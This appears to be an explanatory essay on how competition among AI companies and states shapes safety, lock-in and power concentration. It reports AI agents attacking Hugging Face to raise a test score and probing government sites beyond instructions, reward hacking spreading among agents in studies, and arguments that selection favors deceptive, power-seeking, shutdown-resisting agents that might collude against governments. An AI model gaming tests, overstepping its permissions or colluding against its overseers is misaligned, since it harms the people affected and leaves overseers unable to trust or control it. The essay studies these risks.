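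Bostrom and his co-authors suggest, as a remedy, that each actor give weight to the others' judgment. If 99 competent laboratories could have published the sequence and chose not to, the hundredth should suspect it has made a mistake. This works less well among rivals, who may suspect that the others held back for selfish reasons or are secretly going ahead.

Dividing power among several states or firms makes it more likely that somebody will try any given idea, good or bad. Columbus, for example, needed only one court to back him. This division is useful when failures are small and successes spread, as with most voyages and inventions, but dangerous when a single failure could kill everyone.

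In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom developed this concern further by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home from common materials. It was luck that they require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce.

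Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use technology that could devastate civilization.

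How much the division of power matters depends on the technology. If small groups could build a catastrophic weapon, many separate states could in principle each police their own territory, though one state that failed to do so would endanger the rest. If the technology gave an advantage to whichever great power struck first, better policing at home would not help, and the powers would need an authority or agreement strong enough to restrain them all. Rivalry might also make powers develop new and possibly dangerous technologies faster, since each fears that another will get there first.

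Bostrom's answer is the ability to build much stronger preventive policing, possibly with surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse both. Protection against a black ball could therefore increase the risk of lock-in, as surveillance against bioweapons could. Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows, and on whether defenses such as vaccines could arrive in time. Bostrom presents the hypothesis as worth taking seriously but doesn't claim to have proved it.

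### Keeping AI companies level

Cotra considers keeping several AI companies equally capable, so that none can dominate the others or the state. She points out that this conflicts with preventing AI systems from taking over, because a tighter race leaves each company less slack to align and control its models. She also thinks such a balance would be hard to engineer precisely.

A company that is three months ahead can spend nearly three months on safety and still be first, while a company that is one week ahead can spend less than a week. But during an intelligence explosion, a three-month lead might also be enough to overpower everyone else, so a lead long enough for careful work could endanger the company's rivals. This conflict would be milder if evenly matched competitors could slow down together, since each would gain time without giving up its position.

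Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how a company's promises can depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic had pledged to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped its ability to make them safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The July version of the policy argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

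Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it makes no firm promise to delay when a close rival has doubtful safety measures, which is the danger described in the race models.

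### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

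OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). President Trump, by contrast, told reporters that the United States was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

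Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30 that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted it, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

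The effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay as postponing these capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when training begins.

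Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

The companies gave up some time, so competition does not force them to drop every precaution. But OpenAI acted after alarming failures, and both companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so each lost less ground to the other. Outsiders also have trouble checking what a pause involves. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent the time on other work anyway.

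Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also improve safety. When a responsible practice had drawn new employees to Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He says other companies then almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible where workers or customers can see the practice and care about it. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is also real and that a leading company accelerates the whole field.

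### Would a single project be safer?

Replacing several AI projects with one would end the race between them, but not necessarily the struggle for power. If one project were going to decide the future, ministries, executives and factions would have strong reasons to fight for control of it. Whoever was in charge might also rush to finish before being replaced. Foreign governments with no share in the project might try to steal its work or start their own in secret.

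In the formula for teams that know nobody's capability, the stakes can matter more than the number of competitors. With μ at 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 face none, because *en* is then 1 and each team chooses complete safety. A company that expects to survive in second place, or a country that expects to stay independent, has less reason to take risks. A balance of power could therefore make the race toward powerful AI safer if the competitors believed it would last.

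Competitors can also expose one another's failures. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers reject a careless team's products if its carelessness comes to light. Suppose there are two teams and cutting corners doubles a team's speed. A careless team competing with a careful one would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. If the chance of exposure is *p*, its expected share is

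(2/3) × (1 − p)

which is less than half once *p* is above 25%. The threshold is higher if precautions are expensive, and a large enough prize for finishing first could outweigh the threat of exposure altogether.

In 2026 much of the scrutiny came from people outside the company at fault. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. A single world project might be able to silence such critics. But competition also encourages secrecy, because a company that admits a failure may help its rivals.

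Separate projects are also less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of building a seriously flawed system. If their errors are independent, there is a 0.001% chance that all five systems are flawed and a 41% chance that at least one is. If they all copy the same design, both chances are 10%. Independence therefore makes catastrophe less likely if the sound systems can contain the flawed one, but more likely if one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

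Different AI developers' errors may not be very independent. Cotra expects the AI systems that run different countries' militaries to have been trained in broadly similar ways, which could give all of them reasons to undermine human control. Even if American and Chinese systems ended up with different goals, she thinks they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

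## Does competition itself decide which values survive?

Rival powers could avoid wars and accidents and still end up with a future that none of them wanted. If some values help their holders grow faster, those holders will control more and more of the world, until other values have little influence. This is selection, the process by which traits that help their bearers grow or spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Anyone who tried to reverse the outcome would fall behind. This is a problem for supporters of divided power, because competition would itself be a cause of lock-in.

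### How a small advantage takes over

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to firms, ideas, countries and AI systems.

The Price equation describes how a trait's average changes. Some of the change comes from certain members of a population growing faster than others, and the rest comes from changes within the members themselves. In symbols,

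Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a member has, *w* is the factor by which that member grows, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait grow faster, so the first term measures selection. E also means an average, and Δz is the change in the trait within a member, for example when heirs abandon their parents' values.

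Suppose that a group with unusual values holds 1% of the world's resources and grows by 5% a year, while everyone else grows by 4%. Let *z* be 1 for the group's resources and 0 for the rest, so that the average is the group's share. The covariance in the first year is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, and the share rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the advantage compounds. After *t* years, the ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's is

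(1/99) × (1.05/1.04)^t

which gives the group 2.6% of the total after 100 years, 55% after 500 and 99.3% after 1,000. If AI made growth ten times as fast, at 50% and 40% a year, the group would pass the halfway mark in about 67 years instead of 480.

Fairly small changes prevent this. If a quarter of the group's heirs in each 30-year generation adopted everyone else's values, the second term would cancel the first and the group would never exceed 1%. A yearly tax of 1% on the group's wealth, paid to everyone else, would do the same. Trade can help, because people who buy shares in the group's businesses also earn its 5% return. If the others copied the group's methods after a century, it would stay at 2.6%. The group might also reach physical limits first, since 500 years of growth at 5% would multiply its resources 39 billion times.

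AI could remove the protection that comes from heirs departing from the values they were taught. A group that stored its values in AI systems, as a regime might do to preserve its purposes, could pass them on almost unchanged. Selection would then act on small differences in values that would have blurred from one human generation to the next.

### What people might lose

Scott Alexander (2014) made a popular version of this argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. He described "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something else they value, as AI developers might sacrifice safety. Once some do, the others must follow or lose. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain these traps, but Alexander argued that technology would weaken all three.

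*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behavior, and that the outlook improves if people are only 95% selfish. That small amount of generosity could matter a great deal if people used it to support rules against cheating. But if it only made generous people grow more slowly, competition would select against it too.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a world in which uploads, digital copies of human minds, stay competitive by hiring specialized modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, then their decision-making. An upload that still did its own arithmetic would be doing it as a hobby, and more efficient rivals would gradually replace it. The economy might end up full of very intelligent systems, with no conscious being to enjoy what they produced. In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but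 only those who do nothing except repetitive work survive.

These scenarios may be more likely than they sound, because people today don't behave as selection would favor. Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to a sperm or egg bank, and few people do. Because of this, and because children take many years to grow up, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Without limits on copying, average income could fall to subsistence level even in an extremely productive economy.

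Art and play might survive if they helped the beings who engage in them show off, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because advanced beings could have auditors inspect them directly, much as banks already check a borrower's financial statements instead of his wristwatch.

A group can lose ground without dying out. In the growth example, everyone else has only 45% of the world's resources after 500 years, but that is about 330 million times what they started with. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster if the winners used their share for nothing worthwhile. For the losers, it would be much milder than extinction, provided they kept their property and their values.

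Bostrom thinks markets alone might not ensure this. More productive rivals could rob the slower group or buy laws in their favor. The slower group's values could also drift. Even if a million people wanted worthwhile lives to continue into the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for it.

Bostrom's answer is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that live fuller lives. A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. This is nearly the opposite of the case for divided power. He argues that we have no strong reason to assume selection will avoid such a bad course, but he doesn't predict that it will take one. His singleton could be fairly loose, such as a stable alliance of leading powers. But any authority able to decide which kinds of minds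 prosper could also decide badly, and it would have no rivals to correct it.

### Colonists who can't slow down

Space seems to be a natural escape from this competition, since there is room for everyone. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled why selection might operate there too. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and then launch more seeds. If a colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the expected number of new colonies is

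G = N/A

Hanson showed that *G* must settle at exactly 1 at the frontier, even while plenty of empty oases remain. If *G* were 2, some colonists could leave each oasis a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more seeds on the way, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until nobody can go any faster without dying out, so a colony that launches 1,000 seeds loses 999 of them on average.

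Speed therefore determines which colonists occupy the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted. Those who stopped to build a pleasant society would lose their place at the frontier, and those who rushed ahead could leave large amounts of resources unused.

The model assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that colonies are free to act on those values. It also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them. Hanson thinks enforcement is especially hard when ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. These assumptions fit a divided world better than one in which a central power writes every ship's instructions before departure.

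Carl Shulman has argued that colonists with almost any values could keep up with colonists who want only to expand. For example, a civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can expand just as fast if it postpones creating them until it has claimed everything it can reach. Its ships need only carry some extra instructions. If the instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the ships would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years.

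Even such a tiny handicap would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race will end. Error correction would also keep the instructions from changing by accident.

This is a good answer to Hanson's model, and it also applies to the growth example. A group growing at 4% might have the same opportunities as the 5% group but spend about 1% of its wealth each year on enjoying life. If it could postpone this spending for 500 years, it would still hold 99% of the world's resources instead of 45%.

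The answer, though, depends on a civilization being patient and able to postpone acting on its values. Hanson agreed that a patient civilization could compete in this way but thought it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Machines could have both, but someone must build them that way before the race begins. People who care about those alive today, or about preserving a forest, cannot wait to act until they have reached the last galaxy. A civilization can also stop competing only if it can hold what it has claimed. If conquest remains easy, it will have to keep putting resources into weapons and may never be able to use them for happy lives.

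### Selection among AI agents

On Earth, the competitors may soon be AI agents that firms and armies adapt to their own purposes. In an example from Hendrycks, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should do better on average, and other companies will copy it or lose business. He expects the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, even if nobody designed them to. He calls such agents selfish because they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

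Whether this happens depends on what people reward and what they can detect. If customers abandon a dishonest agent and courts fine its owner, selection will favor honesty. If nobody notices, it will favor skilled dishonesty. Hendrycks also points out that generations matter more than years, and that AI systems could pass through many generations in minutes. That would leave customers and courts little time to react.

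A divided world gives selection more variation to act on. According to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a population adapts faster when it varies more. The variety that keeps AI systems from all sharing one flaw could therefore also help a harmful trait spread.

### How imitation differs from selection

Behavior can also spread without any agent replacing another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

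The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

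Import AI (2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw something similar in a swarm of 100 agents working on open mathematical problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported it.

These agents imitated one another. Vaid used models with fixed weights, so nothing they saw altered the models, and no cheating agent gained resources or produced more copies of itself. In terms of the Price equation, the behavior spread through the second term, changes within members, and not through the first. Hendrycks counts imitation as one way for traits to pass from one generation of AI to the next. That is reasonable for tracking a trait, but for lock-in it matters whether those who behave differently are still around. For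 example, Microsoft's Edge browser uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design prevailed, but Microsoft is still in business and could switch to a different one.

Imitation is also easier to undo. After seeing an accepted cheat, an agent cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

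Imitation could lead to selection if developers train new models on records of accepted work, or retire lower-scoring agents and make more copies of the rest. Vaid says it is an open question whether accepted cheats would then cause lasting misalignment. Developers already choose models partly by their test scores, so an undetected cheat could easily have this effect.

### Can others copy the winner?

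Copying can also stop a group with bad values from taking over. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. He assumed that people with similar resources could use a strategy comparable to any that such a system used to gain influence over the long-run future. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that an opponent has no winning strategy by showing that the player could have used it first. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should keep about 99% of the influence.

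This requires people to have AI that is equally capable and does what they want. Wei Dai objected that these requirements may conflict. An AI that defers to its owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes. It may pass up a subtle strategy because the owner doesn't understand it, while an AI without an owner can go ahead. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to understand every strategy. The owner can ask the AI to gain resources and keep them under the owner's control, and the AI can work out how. But Christiano accepted that people might neglect the long-term future, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

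The assumption also concerns groups of similar size, so copying cannot restore a balance that has been lost. If people lose half their resources before they have good AI, copying will at best let them keep the other half.

Aligned AI could also protect values by making competence independent of them. In the past, a society that valued hard work probably produced more than one that valued leisure, because its own members did the work. If AI does the work equally well for anyone, someone who loves leisure can own a factory as productive as a workaholic's. Competition would then favor better AI without favoring either owner's values. Finnveden and his co-authors thought values might settle by default in this situation, so it prevents one kind of lock-in but may allow another.

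Alignment can protect an owner's values from competition only if it puts the owner at little disadvantage. If a careful owner must check an AI's decisions and a careless one lets it act at once, the careless owner grows faster. Even perfect alignment would not remove the disadvantage of having scruples. An AI whose owner refuses to threaten civilians or manipulate voters has fewer strategies than an AI whose owner permits both. Patience, copying and alignment can therefore preserve people's hopes for the distant future more easily than their limits on what they will do to achieve them. Laws that punish ruthless methods could reduce this disadvantage, but somebody has to enforce them on every competitor.

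### When states and markets no longer need people

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner or operator asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. People visibly influence both by voting, boycotting and striking. The need for human work may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed it.

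Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Companies grow coffee and ship it around the world because people will pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does the work, most of that income will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. Companies might then earn more by supplying AI systems with energy and computing power than by selling coffee to people.

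Rulers, even autocrats, have needed their people to cooperate as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged governments to provide mass education and extend political rights, and it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies. A state funded by taxes on AI profits and policed by machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

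Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because a movement that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI systems that wrote, shared and acted on such ideas could keep a movement going without many human followers.

Competition drives the process in this account. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses to one that doesn't, and people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Anthropic likewise expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost. Companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow them down.

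In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but lose their say over what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the worse outcome could end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and describes them as assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Progress has been very fast so far, and for the argument to hold, it has to continue only until AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply than people.

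It is less clear that rulers and owners would stop serving people they no longer needed. States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing parallel. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, which looks like the milder outcome. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from taxing workers. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and its army. Citizens who own shares in AI companies, and who secure their legal rights while their work still matters, would be in a better position than those who wait.

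A singleton would not solve this problem just by ending competition. Its rulers could keep people in charge of decisions that machines make faster, since no rival would overtake them. But they would have no more need for their subjects' work than competing rulers would.

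## Does a world of many powers tend to end with one?

Competition between powers might also end by itself if one competitor conquers, absorbs or outgrows all the others. If that usually happens in the long run, dividing power only postpones a singleton. The value of dividing power as a safeguard would then depend on how long the delay lasts.

### Five thousand years of larger states

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, writes that people lived in independent bands or villages until perhaps 5000 BCE, when villages began to combine into larger units at an increasing pace. He attributes this to war in places that people could not leave. A defeated village could move away if land was plentiful, but if desert, sea or mountains surrounded the farmland, it had to submit to the winners and pay them tribute. Today the losers of a war have no empty land to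 move to anywhere on Earth. Carneiro later extrapolated the trend and projected a world state around 2300.

Taagepera's projection of a world state around the year 4000 leaves much more time, but the date depends heavily on how one counts states. The effective number of 24 states is based on area. Taagepera also calculated the number based on population, and found that it fell from about a thousand to 15 over 5,000 years. If each number kept falling at its average rate, the one based on area would reach 1 around the year 3500 and the one based on population around 5200.

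Many states have also broken up despite this trend. In Taagepera's data, the median large state stayed above half its peak size for only 130 years. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires dissolved. Unification has also been much more common in some regions than in others. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* describes a map by Peter Turchin of where the largest states before 1800 began. Many started in North China and Southwest Asia, and few in Europe or Southeast Asia.

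*Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005) predicts that the trend will probably end in a single world state, but adds that new institutions for cooperation have changed how political units grow. If so, the pace of past conquests is a poor guide to when that state would form.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued, without relying on extrapolation, that two pressures push states toward a common authority. Weapons become more destructive, which makes independence more dangerous, and people and states keep struggling until others recognize them as equals. Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years. He did not think a world empire could be the final stage, because subjects without equal recognition would keep resisting it.

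"Inevitable" is too strong, since a war that killed everyone would end the process early. AI also threatens the more hopeful half of the argument, because resistance can undermine an unjust empire only if the empire cannot suppress it forever. Rulers with loyal AI systems might be able to suppress it indefinitely, which would keep the world at the stage Wendt considered unstable.

### How Qin defeated its rivals

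China's Warring States period is the clearest case of a divided system that ended in conquest. Seven large states fought, traded and made alliances for more than two centuries, much as European states did later. Then one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BCE.

The political scientist Victoria Hui compared the two systems in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). In both, she argues, rivals could combine against a state that tried to dominate the rest, and expansion became more expensive the further it went.

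Qin met the expense of conquest by reorganizing itself for war. From 356 BCE its minister Shang Yang registered households, gave farmers land, taxed them directly, conscripted the men and promoted soldiers according to how many enemies they killed. The other states allied against Qin several times, but they also fought one another for territory, and Qin used bribery and deception to break up their alliances. In the traditional account, a Qin envoy promised the state of Chu 600 *li* of land (about 250 km) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Once Chu had done so, he said he had promised only six. When Qin later attacked its rivals one by one, Qi stayed out of the fighting until it was the only one left.

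European rulers more often raised money and troops in ways that weakened their own states. They hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices, so a king could win battles and still go bankrupt, as Philip II of Spain did several times. After the Revolution, France moved closer to Qin's methods by conscripting its people, and Napoleon then nearly dominated the continent. In Hui's view, Europe stayed divided partly because of choices its rulers could have made differently.

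This is consistent with the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, in which geography was enough to keep Europe divided. Mountains and seas may have made conquest expensive, while bad finances kept rulers from paying for it. The Chinese case is more worrying for anyone who hopes that rivals will copy a leader's advantages. Several of Qin's rivals lost even though they had carried out similar reforms, some of them before Qin did.

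Hui also contributed to a broader study by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007). *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* drew on eight cases from ancient and non-European state systems over more than 2,000 years, including the rises of Assyria, Rome and Qin. It found no general tendency toward balance. States often saw a dangerous power growing and failed to stop it, because each hoped that others would bear the burden or tried to make a separate deal. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarizes a scholar's review of four books on the subject, likewise concludes that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory, though a weaker version might hold.

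Eight cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and famous conquests may attract more study than uneventful balances of power. The reasons some systems stayed divided are more informative. According to Wohlforth and colleagues, would-be empires often failed because they could not administer what they conquered, or because strong new states entered the system from outside. AI may weaken the first obstacle by making conquered territory easier to control. The second no longer exists, because the system now covers the whole Earth and no new state can enter from outside.

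### When one failure is enough

Assyria, Qin and Rome all fell in the end. Qin's dynasty lasted only 15 years after its victory. Conquest mattered less in a world where empires kept breaking up again, and a simple formula shows how much less. Suppose that each year a divided world has a chance *a* of coming under one power, and a united world has a chance *b* of breaking up. In the long run, the share of time that the world spends divided is

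b / (a + b)

Suppose a divided world has a 0.1% chance of uniting each year (*a*), and a united world has a 0.5% chance of breaking up each year (*b*). A united world then lasts 200 years on average, and the world is divided 83% of the time. If *b* falls to 0.001%, the world is divided about 1% of the time.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. In that case *b* is zero. Mathematicians call a condition that a system can enter but never leave an absorbing state. A balance of power that faces an absorbing state has to survive every year, while unification has to happen only once. With a constant yearly chance *a* of collapse, the chance that the world is still divided after *t* years is

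(1 − a)^t

If a balance of power has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000. Even a balance that looks safe in any one century will almost certainly fail over the periods that matter for permanent lock-in.

The argument is much weaker if the yearly chance of a divided world collapsing into one power falls over time. If the yearly chances add up to a finite total, a divided world has some chance of lasting forever. The table compares three worlds that all start with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse.

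| Yearly chance of collapse | Still divided after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0% |
| Is 0.1/(100 + *t*) in year *t* | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Halves every 100 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the middle row, the chance that division fails drops by half in the first century and by nine-tenths after 900 years. But it drops so slowly that its sum over time grows without limit, so division eventually fails, although it may last for millions of years. In the bottom row, almost all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and a world that survives them faces little danger afterwards.

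The yearly chance of unification might fall because defenses improve, or because nobody can surprise the others with a new weapon once all the major inventions exist. It might instead be very high for a short time. If the arrival of advanced AI brought a 20% chance of unification within a decade, followed by a 0.001% chance each year, the world would have a 79% chance of still being divided after 1,000 years, and nearly all the risk would come in the first decade.

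### How AI could widen a lead

Cotra gives a reason to expect danger in such a short period. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, which doesn't matter much while models improve gradually. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in capability.

Suppose the amount of useful work that a company's AI can do doubles every year. A three-month lead then gives the company an advantage of about 19%. If the amount doubles every month, the same lead gives an eightfold advantage, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000-fold. A rival three months behind still reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the gap is decisive only if the leader can use those months to do something that others cannot undo. Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast progress becomes.

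Whether one power comes to dominate also depends on which parts of AI development speed up. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect power to concentrate in one country or company during a software explosion, in which AI improves AI programs without needing better chips. Rivals might see little of this from outside. Davidson and colleagues expect power to spread more widely in a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI also speeds up the design and production of chips, work that involves many industries in many countries.

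Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without intending to. Someone has to decide whom the AI obeys when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI soon becomes superintelligent, the board may control most of the economy and be able to disarm other countries without bloodshed. The board could still give power away, for example by releasing the model or handing control to elected leaders, but it would decide whether to do so.

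Ending with one power requires a large and fast intelligence explosion that depends little on outsiders. The essay treats these conditions as uncertain. A slow or short explosion would give competitors time to catch up and governments time to react.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

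When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AI could change this because a country could turn its output directly into more workers, by building more robots and computers, and those workers would produce still more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In Davidson's illustration, output *Y* grows in proportion to its own square:

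dY/dt = k × Y²

which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where *Y₀* is the starting output and *k* is the same for every country. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. When *kt* reaches 0.4, the smaller country's output is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so it has grown by two-thirds. The larger country's output is 2/0.2, or 10. Its lead has widened from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. By the time the smaller country has nearly doubled, at 1.96, the larger one has reached 100 and leads by 51 to 1. Soon afterwards the formula gives the larger country an infinite output, so physical limits must stop this kind of growth at some point. The lead could already be enormous by then.

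Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead of the rest of the world. Countries that trade grow partly as one economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If the United States had 25% and everyone else traded as one bloc with 75%, the bloc would pull ahead. Under the same formula, its lead would widen from 3:1 to 21:1 by the time the American economy had grown by 43%.

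A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could safely refuse to trade. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but if US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one third of it to eight thirds, the US share would be 73%. China could do the same if it led in AI. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

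Davidson also thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. No existing company earns even 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's productive equipment, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first thought a doubling time of a year was more realistic just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years even if nobody else grew. He later came to think faster doubling was more likely, because the company might already have gone through a software explosion.

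### What could hold a leader back?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Copying a discovery is easier than making it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, the announcement alone helped others reproduce it. Rivals can also train their own models on a public model's answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

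In the growth formula, complete sharing would stop the lead from widening. If each country could use everything either had learned, both would grow at the same rate, which would depend on their combined size, and a 2-to-1 lead would stay 2 to 1.

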